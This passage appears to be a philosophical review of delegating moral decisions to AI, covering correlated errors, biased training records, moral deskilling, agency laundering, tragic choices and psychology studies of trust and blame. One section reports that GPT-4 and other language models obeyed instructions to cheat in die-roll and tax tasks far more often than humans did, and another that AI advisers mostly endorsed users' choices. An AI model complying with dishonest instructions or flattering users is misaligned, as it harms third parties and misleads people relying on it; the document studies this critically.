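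People are drawn to convenient numbers too, and Solove and Matsumi themselves complain about how much attention people pay to law school rankings. Their objection applies better to scoring tools than to current language models, which can read both an applicant's essay and her grades. They wrote in 2024 that machines could not incorporate morality or value judgements, but current models can write persuasive moral justifications. Their point that automation can change the question being decided holds up better. If the system that dismisses Fabiana predicts next year's sales, it may predict them very accurately and still leave her years of training new staff out of account.

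### The same error many times

An error rate also does not show how the errors are spread among people. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses one in ten applicants who would repay. If their loan officers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse Elena is one in 1,000. If the banks use the same AI system and it gives all three the same answer, the chance is one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared system a single mistake can keep Elena from opening her bakery.

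Solove and Matsumi make a similar point about bias. A prejudiced manager affects the people who apply to her, and another manager may not share her prejudice, but an AI system can apply the same bias to everyone. They quote Stijn Broecke's warning, written for the OECD, that AI in hiring could "systematize and multiply bias". They add that human disagreement may reflect real differences in values, so making every decision alike could be oppressive.

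The formula can allow for this if the two deciders' errors are assigned different amounts of harm. Suppose loan officers are wrong in 10% of cases and the system in 5%, but each of the system's errors does twice as much harm because applicants cannot escape it by going elsewhere. The expected harm is then equal, so a preference for humans that only breaks ties would be enough to favour the loan officers.

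Human errors are not fully independent either. If loan officers everywhere distrust people who have been out of work, Elena may fare no better with them. A shared system is also easier to repair, since one correction can help every later applicant, while a bank would have to persuade its loan officers one at a time. But someone has to find the fault first, and they cannot tell from an overall error rate that most of the errors affect carers. Elena may be best protected if lenders use several different systems, or if she can appeal to someone who does not rely on the system that rejected her.

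### Biased records

The measured error rate may be misleading. Suppose Camilla's company trains its AI system on managers' past dismissals and tests whether it makes the same choices. If the managers were unfair to part-time staff, the system will learn the same unfairness, and the test will count its unfair decisions as correct. The true error rate could then be much higher than a measured rate of 5%.

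Solove and Matsumi argue that accuracy and freedom from bias can conflict even when the records are correct. If a society treats some groups badly, a system that predicts people's outcomes will reflect that treatment. Removing race and sex from the data may not prevent bias, because the system can still favour traits such as height or athleticism.

Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination but thinks that well-built ones can reduce it. Lobel goes further and claims that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall. This is compatible with Susienka's observation that COMPAS gave more false alarms about black defendants, because judges working alone might have treated them even worse. Researchers would have to compare COMPAS's predictions and judges' decisions with what defendants in each racial group went on to do, which is difficult because no one can observe whether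 someone kept in prison would have reoffended if released.

### Decisions without a right answer

The formula needs error rates, and some moral decisions may not have any. A court can be right or wrong about whether Owen burgled the house. Solove and Matsumi doubt that it can be right or wrong about the length of his sentence, which depends on the purpose of punishment and how to balance fairness to him against the interests of others. Predicting whether he will reoffend doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the prediction affects his sentence and prison may change what he does.

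Conitzer thinks the lack of an agreed moral standard is a good reason to worry about automated moral decisions. Researchers have precise theories of logic, probability and strategy that have helped them build systems that prove theorems and play poker better than people. Ethics has no comparable theory that most people accept. Following a simple version of utilitarianism, for example, might mean killing a patient with a minor illness so that his organs could save several others.

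He thinks the most promising approach is for AI systems to learn from people's moral judgements. Developers could then measure how often a system agrees with a panel. If it agreed more often than a typical judge does, that would be a reason to trust it more than that judge. But the test could not show that the system was wiser than the panel, because any disagreement would count as the system's error. If the panel shared a prejudice, for example, a fairer system would get a lower score.

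The outcome argument still has some force without a complete standard. Two years and three years might both be defensible sentences for Owen, but life imprisonment would not be, and neither would an extra year because the judge had taken a bribe. If an AI system made fewer of these clear mistakes, offenders would have a strong reason to want it. But its record on clear cases would not settle which of the defensible sentences Owen should get. Similarly, software may be far better than any committee at finding matches in a kidney exchange, but that does not show how much it should matter that a patient has children.

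## Delegation and its effects on the person who delegates

If Camilla's AI system nearly always dismisses the right employee, her staff may have little reason to want her to decide instead, but Camilla might have a reason of her own. Choosing whom to dismiss is unpleasant, but managers learn to be fair by doing it. Several philosophers think that people who hand such choices to machines lose something themselves. This loss would be separate from anything Fabiana loses when software decides her case.

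### Moral Shrinking

Semler describes an extreme case she calls Moral Shrinking, in which AI systems become accurate at moral decisions in a wide range of situations without becoming moral agents. People respond by handing over all their moral decisions, until they do almost nothing for themselves except set up the systems.

Semler thinks this world would be worse than ours even if people accepted full responsibility for what their systems did. For example, a manager might sign a statement every evening accepting responsibility for her software's decisions that day. She would be accountable for those decisions, but she would not have treated anybody fairly or unfairly herself. Semler holds that moral action is valuable for its own sake, and this world would have hardly any of it.

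Semler admits that people could not reach this point without doing wrong, because some decisions belong to a relationship. She thinks it would be wrong to let anyone else, human or machine, choose her partner's birthday present. But few decisions are like this, and people can change their roles to have fewer of them. If Camilla's company required executives to decide dismissals in person, she could not delegate them even to her assistant, but the company could drop the rule.

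Semler argues that people in this world swap a hard decision for an easy one each time they delegate. Even if each choice to delegate counts as a moral decision, so that they still make plenty, she thinks the moral part of people's lives can shrink when they give up the important decisions as well as when they make fewer.

The example is more convincing about a whole life than about one decision, because Semler's comparison with promising does not show that each moral action adds value. Semler can answer that a dismissal is both difficult and important. But then Camilla would lose just as much by asking her assistant manager to decide, since she would not be deciding then either. Semler accepts in a footnote that her worry may count against delegating moral decisions in general.

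When Camilla delegates the decision to the assistant manager, he gains what she gives up, because he has to weigh the two employees' claims and treat them fairly. Nobody has to do this if the software decides, so Moral Shrinking is mainly a loss to a society. A person can shrink their own moral life without using software, as a rich man does when his staff have every difficult conversation for him.

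### Moral skill

Delegation might also make people worse at the decisions they keep. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has written about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral abilities through lack of use. Suppose Camilla lets the AI system settle every staff problem for ten years. Then an employee tells her that a colleague is bullying him and begs her to keep it secret. Camilla has to respond right away, but she is out of practice at noticing what matters in such conversations.

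Vallor's concern comes from virtue ethics, which makes good character central to morality. Semler points out that people who reject virtue ethics should worry too, because everyone has to make some moral decisions unaided. She adds that people who stop dealing with one another morally may become isolated, much as people do when they stop seeing friends.

The need to keep people practised at making decisions can justify some extra mistakes now. Hospitals let trainee doctors treat patients under supervision, although a senior doctor might do better, because future patients will need experienced doctors. A company could similarly ask its managers to decide some cases themselves so that they can spot the software's errors and take over if it fails. This mostly benefits the staff.

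How much skill people would lose is an empirical question, and Semler supports her answer only with the general point that skills need practice. A good test would compare how people handle moral problems on their own before and after several months of relying on an AI system, with a control group that had not used one. The size of the risk also depends on how much people delegate. *The social consequences of AI delegation* observes that more and more people consult language models about health, law, money and personal matters, but that the evidence that they let the models deliberate for them is uneven. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's theft and then argues with its answer may get more practice than she would have alone.

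The philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that losing these abilities would not excuse anyone. Relying on AI may leave a person less able to take a responsible attitude to her decisions, but she is still free to look into how the system works, unlike someone with a gun to her head. Unless someone has deceived or forced her, she may be to blame for letting her judgement decline. This seems right about Camilla, who chose to rely on the system, but less fair to a junior manager whose employer has required her to use it since her first day.

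### Taking advice without deferring

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that AI will weaken what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. For Aristotle, exercising this ability is part of living well, so a person who stopped using it would be worse off even if all her decisions turned out fine. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, an article in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, replies that even highly advanced artificial moral agents need not have this effect. The argument goes roughly as follows:

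1. To be responsible for an action, an agent must control it and understand its moral significance.
2. A machine might have enough control, but without feelings it cannot understand why an action matters morally.
3. So people remain responsible for decisions they make with a machine's help.
4. Because they are responsible, they have a strong incentive to examine its advice instead of simply accepting it.
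5. Examining the advice exercises their practical wisdom, and can improve it.

Yang takes the distinction between heeding advice and deferring to it from Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku. A hospital committee deciding which patient should receive a liver could use an AI to collect the medical records, estimate each patient's chance of survival and find similar past cases. The committee would then have more time to consider how to weigh length of life against quality of life. If the AI recommended a different patient from the one the committee preferred, the members would have to work out which choice was mistaken, and they would learn from doing so.

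The second step relies on a link between feeling and moral understanding that Semler rejects, but the fourth step is weaker. People can be responsible for a decision without feeling responsible for it. Yang discusses the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of someone who comes home tired, knows that a walk would do him good, and sits down in front of the television anyway. Yang replies that moral decisions have higher stakes than an evening walk. Higher stakes may keep the liver committee alert for its first few cases. But if the machine's recommendation matches the committee's view in 19 cases out of 20, the members will have a disagreement to learn from in only one, and by the hundredth case they may have stopped forming a view before they read the recommendation.

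Yang also argues that people should keep authority because errors accumulate. A machine that is right 95% of the time has about a 77% chance of getting five judgements in a row right, and about a 60% chance of getting ten. The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent, but it applies to people too. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

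Yang's proposal works best as advice about how to use AI. A manager who writes down her own choice and her reasons before she looks at the system's answer would get the practice that Vallor thinks people need. But doing so would take nearly as long as deciding without the system, and Camilla is delegating because she has no time.

### Less evil or more agency

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged or whose interests count morally. Babies are moral patients but not moral agents, and most adults are both. In 2019 Danaher warned that AI could turn adults into little more than moral patients. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, reports two parts of Danaher's argument. If machines take over most jobs, people will lose one of the main places where they develop and use moral virtues. Where people still have a role, it may amount to "rubber-stamping" a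 machine's recommendation, which takes very little agency.

Berber adds that many people would welcome this. Moral decisions are stressful, and anyone who makes them risks guilt and punishment. The strain of ethical dilemmas can make people in demanding professions want to leave. Berber also asks whether the loss of agency might be worth it. Suppose engineers build a machine that gives the morally correct answer in every situation, or just one that causes far less harm than people do. Humanity would have to choose between reducing evil and remaining moral agents.

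Berber compares this with the old theological question of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga defended one answer, that God gave people free will and that its value outweighs the evil people do with it. On this view, God faced a similar choice and preferred agency. Berber notes that the cases differ, because people who had handed their decisions to machines could take them back.

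The comparison does not show that people should make the choice Plantinga attributes to God. Even people who think free will justifies the existence of evil want the police to stop murderers. Societies restrict what people can do to one another, and few people regret the resulting loss of agency. A doctor might become wiser by diagnosing Nadia without help, but Nadia should not have to stay ill for the doctor's benefit.

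Berber sets out three responses. People could give up moral agency to machines, stop using the machines, or look for a compromise in which the machine explains its advice and a person makes the decision. The compromise is the most attractive in theory, but it may lose the benefits of speed, and it is unclear when a person should overrule a system that makes fewer mistakes than she does. Berber suggests choosing a response for each area separately, since saving hundreds of lives might justify giving up some agency while a bigger profit might not.

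Berber also points out that people have given up moral agency before. Legal systems forbid victims from punishing offenders themselves, and most people regard this as progress. This is a good reply to the view that delegating moral decisions is always degrading. But a victim who leaves punishment to a court passes moral agency to other people, a judge and perhaps a jury, which would not happen if the judge were a machine.

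### Citizens who stop deciding

Susienka examines how delegation affects people as citizens. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that every mature person should take part in forming the values people live by together. Dewey held that democracies begin to fail when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" because they feel shut out and think their views make no difference. Susienka expects something similar if AI systems infer people's wishes from their data and act for them. People might stop seeing the community's decisions as their own. In her view, this would harm their dignity because they would be treating themselves as having nothing to contribute.

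Susienka also gives a more specific reason, about the law. A judge who has to send people like Owen to prison every week has to keep asking whether the punishment is fair. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's claim that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. Some Americans broke the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and juries have sometimes acquitted defendants because they thought the law was unjust. A system that predicted verdicts from past cases might apply a bad law perfectly without anyone having to confront its effects.

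The point about the law is the stronger of the two, because it identifies a task that people now perform and might stop performing. The point about democracy needs qualifying, because Dewey was describing people who felt excluded, and a town that votes to let software schedule its road repairs has not excluded anyone. Citizens also already delegate most political decisions to politicians and officials, and many rarely think about those decisions afterwards. But they can question politicians and vote them out. Whether AI would further weaken citizens' sense of responsibility probably depends on whether they could still challenge its decisions and change them.

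### Choices that leave a stain

Some moral decisions are so painful that it might be better for people not to have to make them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses decisions in which a person has conflicting obligations and must fail in one of them. For example, a doctor with two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, may have time to save only one.

Some philosophers deny that such a doctor fails in any duty, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Danaher instead follows Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If you think you got married on a Friday and the certificate shows it was a Saturday, you drop the belief. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Williams thought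 moral conflicts leave the same kind of remainder, so the doctor may save the right patient and still feel for years that she failed the other.

According to Danaher, people deal with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can make the choice and live with it, which develops their character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can pass the choice to someone else. For example, two farmers who cannot agree on a fair division of a field may do best to let an arbitrator divide it. But delegating to a person only shifts the burden to them. Social media companies pay moderators to look at violent and abusive material so that users don't have to see it, and many moderators find the work traumatic. Danaher argues that a machine can take over the choice without suffering.

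He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and accepts that people who delegate too much may lose their moral agency. Semler, who cites him, agrees that in rare cases it might be better to let an AI system make a hard, high-stakes decision.

One objection is that a lottery would do just as well. Danaher agrees that drawing lots is sometimes the best method, for instance when a life raft can hold only two of three sailors. But a health service dividing its budget between hospitals wants their claims weighed against one another, and there may be too many for a person to keep in mind.

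In another objection, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. He sees no reason why a hospital's managers should be less responsible for a bad budget if they let a machine draw it up than if they drew it up themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the resulting choice is not, as when the farmers go to an arbitrator. He also doubts that anyone should be held responsible for a tragic choice.

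That second reply weakens the case for using a machine. If the doctor deserves no blame for saving the younger patient, people can stop blaming her and still leave the decision to her. Danaher could answer that the doctor would still feel guilty even if everyone forgave her, as many people would. But a written rule can also relieve some of her guilt, because a doctor who follows a hospital's policy on scarce ventilators does not choose which patient goes without one. Machines have a clear advantage only where the decision is too complicated for such a rule.

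Danaher concedes that machines can also make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because their designers may have to state exactly how much each consideration counts. He suggests that it may sometimes be better to use a system that does not reveal how it balances them. This might comfort the staff, but the family of a patient refused a ventilator could reasonably want to know whether his age counted against him. It also conflicts with Susienka's view that someone should feel the weight of such a decision. If she is right, the doctor's distress is partly a way of taking the patient seriously, so the patient would also lose something if a hospital removed it completely.

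### Agency laundering

People can also use delegation to escape blame they deserve. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures her responsibility for a result by letting another person or a system make the decision. Danaher describes their main example, Facebook's response when its advertising system helped to place antisemitic adverts. The company promised to change its practices, but it cited the complexity of its algorithms and denied responsibility for what had already happened. Yet Facebook had chosen to use those algorithms, saved the cost of having staff approve the adverts, and made money from them.

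Danaher replies that where a choice is truly tragic, there is no responsibility worth hiding. To stop people from abusing this excuse, he wants them to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests insurance funds for anyone who suffers unexpected harm. But the people who would benefit from the excuse are often the ones who describe the choice. Camilla's company could call its redundancies a tragic necessity when it had simply decided to pay its shareholders more.

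Semler thinks agency laundering is wrong partly because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. But executives can also launder their agency through people, for instance by hiring consultants to recommend redundancies the executives have already decided on. The consultants are moral agents, yet the executives are still hiding behind them, so the main wrong seems to be the deception. AI may make the deception easier, since a human consultant can tell a journalist what the executives asked for.

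### The die-roll experiments

Danaher, Yang and Susienka all make assumptions about how people behave when they delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

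In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, with three different ways of instructing the machine. In a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies gave very similar results:

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
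| Reported every roll themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule stating what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as liars. A dial lets them ask for more money without telling the machine to lie. This fits the difference between the dial and the rules, but it does not explain why honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, a result the researchers had not predicted. Someone who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has explicitly told the machine to lie. Having a machine tell the lie may be enough to make lying easier.

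These two studies compare using a machine with doing the task oneself, so they do not show whether delegating to a person would have had the same effect. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. The researchers then tried a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35% of the income they declared. Participants asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked humans to, 83% compared with 85%.

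When people use the same words to instruct a human and a machine, they are about equally dishonest. Much of the danger seems to come from vague controls like the dial. Bosses can be vague with people too, for instance by demanding that sales double without asking how. But some evidence suggests that people expect less honesty from machines. When participants could choose an agent by looking at its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

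The clearest difference between the human and AI agents was in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that in the die-roll task people obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. In the tax game the figures were 26% and 61%. Many of the people refused even though obeying would have earned them a bonus. A manager who gave such an order in the die-roll task would therefore be more than twice as likely to have it carried out by the machine as by a human assistant, despite being equally dishonest in both cases.

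GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also usually obeyed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard was a sentence in the user's instructions that forbade the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about honesty worked less well, and GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to the safeguards.

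A practical advantage of delegating to a moral agent is that the agent might refuse. If Camilla told her assistant manager to get rid of whoever had complained about her, his refusal would protect the employee and perhaps make Camilla think again. But this advantage depends on whether the agent refuses, and many of the human agents did not. An AI system that reliably refused would protect the employee just as well.

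### Sharing ten dollars with ChatGPT's help

In the die-roll task, participants who cheated took money from the researchers. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied a decision that affected another participant. Each "allocator" received $10 and chose how much to give to a stranger. Allocators could decide alone or involve ChatGPT, which would then transfer the money by sending the stranger a payment code. About 35% of allocators involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer.

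The allocators who involved ChatGPT gave the stranger significantly less. To test whether this was only because the allocators felt more distant from them, the researchers ran a version in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps. They conclude that many people think an AI system can take on some moral responsibility, and that involving it makes selfishness feel less bad.

Allocators whom the researchers classed as prosocial, who normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that those who chose to involve it were less generous to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that generous people have more guilt to avoid. If so, delegation may be most tempting to people whose consciences would otherwise restrain them. Allocators who thought ChatGPT was more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it, though some may have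 come to believe this because it suited them.

An older experiment, reported in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), found no such effect. People divided money jointly with either another person or a machine. They felt equally responsible and guilty in both cases, and the difference in their choices was small and statistically insignificant. The results may differ because this machine was a partner in the decision, whereas ChatGPT could talk and carried out the allocator's own choice. People's ideas about machines may also have changed since 2018.

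### Feeling responsible and being responsible

The evidence about what people feel is less direct than the evidence about what they do. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. Zoe Rahwan, who helped lead the study, said in *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, that people have a moral compass but that delegating to AI "makes it easier to ignore". This is a plausible reading of the results, and it counts against Yang's view, which relies on people's responsibility to keep them engaged.

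None of the experiments shows that people who delegate are actually less responsible. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit", expecting the machine to report sixes, has arranged a lie to get money. She is responsible for it, just as she would be if she had paid a friend to lie for her. An allocator who keeps nine dollars is also responsible for that choice, whoever sends the code. In these cases the machine does what the person wanted, so there is no responsibility gap of the kind that worried Matthias, and if people feel less guilty, they are mistaken.

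The experiments also do not test Moral Shrinking or the loss of moral skill. They measured single decisions about small sums, in which people knew what honesty or generosity required. They do give some reason to doubt that people are eager to delegate everything. In the later studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves said they would rather do it themselves in future. But the task was dull and took a few minutes, and people might feel differently about a decision that worried them.

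For a company like Camilla's, the most useful result is how much the form of the instructions mattered. If its software has a setting marked "reduce staff costs", a manager can get rid of an expensive older employee without admitting to herself that his age was the reason. If she has to write down which facts should count and how much, she may still be unfair, but she will find it harder not to notice.

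## Intuitions about moral decisions made by AI

Semler expects her readers to agree that Camilla should ask the assistant manager, even though the AI system is just as accurate. Susienka expects hers to feel that Owen has missed out on something when a machine gives him the right sentence. Both also give arguments, but those arguments would persuade fewer people without this reaction. Psychologists have studied how many people share it and what causes it.

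Studies of these intuitions address different questions, and the answers can differ. Someone may think an AI system's moral judgement is excellent and still not want it to make the decision. They may also blame it for a mistake as much as they would blame a person.

### The doctor and the computer

Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada for *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In one, 240 people read that either a committee or a supercomputer would make parole decisions, and rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. The committee averaged 3.42 and the computer 1.80, an effect size of *d* = 1.61. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

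People may simply have expected the computer to decide badly, so in other studies Bigman and Gray told participants the outcome. In their scenario, a boy called Jason will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him. Either Dr Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants found HealthComp less acceptable than Dr Jones both when Jason died (*d* = 0.79) and when he recovered (*d* = 0.62).

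However, a good result does not prove that the decider was reliable, so participants could be glad that Jason recovered and still suspect that HealthComp had been lucky. In a better test, 201 people chose between HealthComp and Dr Jones after reading their success rates. When both were right 75% of the time, only 7% chose HealthComp, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95% and Dr Jones's was 75%.

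Most of these people seem to give human decisions some priority, but not absolute priority. By the formula for weighted priority, those who still chose Dr Jones acted as if having a human decide mattered more than a fifth as much as avoiding an error, unless they doubted the figures.

Accuracy mattered much less when people could not compare deciders. About 400 other people rated only one decider each, and a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored slightly lower than Dr Jones with 75%, though this gap could be due to chance.

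### How good people think the advice is

People often prefer an AI system's moral reasoning to a person's when they do not know who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the higher ratings to writing style and notes that undergraduates wrote the human evaluations.

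*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

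Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how people respond when they learn the source of ethical advice. They divided 642 participants into three groups and gave them dilemmas from Appiah's column. GPT-4 was given an example of Appiah's writing to imitate, so style should have mattered less.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Share of choices for AI |
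|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which was more useful | 53.7% |

The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the difference between them shows the effect of naming the sources. Participants who knew the sources chose GPT-4's advice about seven fewer times in every hundred. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, they rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's (*d* = 0.18). Participants who did not know the sources rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

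The larger rise, from 27% to 47%, is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues suggest that people became less averse to AI advice once they saw how good it was, but they acknowledge that the question had also changed. Someone could, without contradiction, prefer to ask a human expert and still find GPT-4's answer more useful.

People can also rate an AI adviser highly without acting on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The researchers truthfully told those who received advice whether it came from ChatGPT or a person. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers. Participants rated ChatGPT as much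 more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) and rational (*d* = 0.98) than the human advisers. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The human advisers were strangers rather than experts and wrote about 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525. The ratings therefore do not show that people prefer AI advice to equally thorough human advice.

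### Whether people want AI to decide

In Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), participants read identical advice from a human or an AI adviser. In the first of four studies, 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. They trusted the AI adviser less and were less willing to rely on it in future. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for how much participants agreed with the advice, and the standardised effects on trust were 0.14 and 0.32 in two types of dilemma.

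Even participants who agreed with the AI adviser expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke than good advice from a human. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, found similar distrust among people who agreed with a robot; one participant wrote that they did not trust "the morals of a computer".

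Other people give reasons unrelated to accuracy. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI would follow rigid criteria, and they wanted what the researchers call "negotiability", the chance to go beyond the formal rules. Elena might want a loan officer who could hear why she had stopped working and make an exception. That is reasonable, but it is an objection to inflexible systems rather than to AI as such. A language model that could consider her explanation might offer more negotiability than an officer who could not override a score.

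People may prefer AI to humans when they worry about human motives. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, ran five studies about upholding moral rules already set by others, such as checking that suppliers do not use forced labour. Participants rated AI more favourably than humans in this role, largely because they thought it had no ulterior motives. This result is hard to explain by a general dislike of machines.

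### Whom people blame

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. A human or an AI system advised on bail in the first experiment and made the decision in the second. Participants rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, including "It is the (agent)'s task to protect the defendant's rights."

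Participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans and held them equally responsible for causing the result. But they assigned AI systems less responsibility for the job itself, meaning the tasks, authority and obligations that come with it. They expected both humans and AI systems to justify their decisions.

Later studies show that blame depends heavily on the case. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants blamed an AI system more than its user when the system itself chose harmful means to pursue the user's harmless goal. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues described bank employees who worked with either an AI system or another person. When the team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who had caused it, participants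 held the employee more responsible if the partner was an AI system. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, the difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale (*d* = 0.24 to 0.71). Participants seemed to think the AI system had less freedom to act differently.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In an estimated 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation, much of its share went to its user or the victim. Victims might therefore receive less compensation because jurors had wanted to blame the AI system.

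These results are a problem for anyone who relies on common intuitions to rank AI decisions below human decisions. People's reluctance to let machines decide supports Semler's view of Camilla's choice, but their willingness to blame machines conflicts with her view that AI systems cannot do wrong. If she replies that people are confused about blame, she needs a reason to think they are less confused about who should decide.

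### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that it has causes unrelated to its truth. Applied to the preference for human decisions, it goes like this:

1. People rate the same moral judgement lower when they think an AI system made it.
2. The words and the recommendation are the same, so the lower rating does not respond to any fault in them.
3. Its likely causes are prejudice against machines or false beliefs about their accuracy.
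4. A reaction with these causes is not evidence that the judgement has less moral value.
5. So the intuition that human decisions are better, all else being equal, gives little support to ranking AI decisions lower.

The evidence for the first step is good, although the effect in Meincke and colleagues' experiment was small. Myers and Everett's finding about flukes supports the third step. A reader who accepts that Camilla's AI system is as accurate as her assistant may still imagine it making a strange choice next time. The reader's unease would then be about accuracy, which the example was supposed to set aside.

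In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe other causes that would support the argument. People often do not know why algorithms perform well, and they forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Sunstein and Gaffe say that algorithm aversion, the preference for human over algorithmic judgement, appears to be a serious mistake when the algorithm does better. But if Camilla's two deciders are equally accurate, choosing the assistant does not reduce accuracy, so it cannot be a mistake of that kind.

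People may rate AI advice highly partly because it flatters them, just as they may rate it poorly partly out of prejudice. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Participants who thought their adviser agreed with them found the adviser less manipulative.

### When the source matters

A more basic objection to the second step of the argument is that two identical texts can differ in value because of who produced them. If a friend forgets your birthday and sends a moving apology, you may think less of it once you learn that a chatbot wrote it. The apology is then weaker evidence that she is sorry, so your reaction would not be prejudice.

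*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) supports this reply. Participants read messages that apologised to or blamed someone, some of them labelled as written with AI's help, and judged how likely each message was to come from a warm or a cold person. The label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and a blaming message weaker evidence of coldness. If people had just disliked anything to do with AI, the label should have made the blaming messages look worse.

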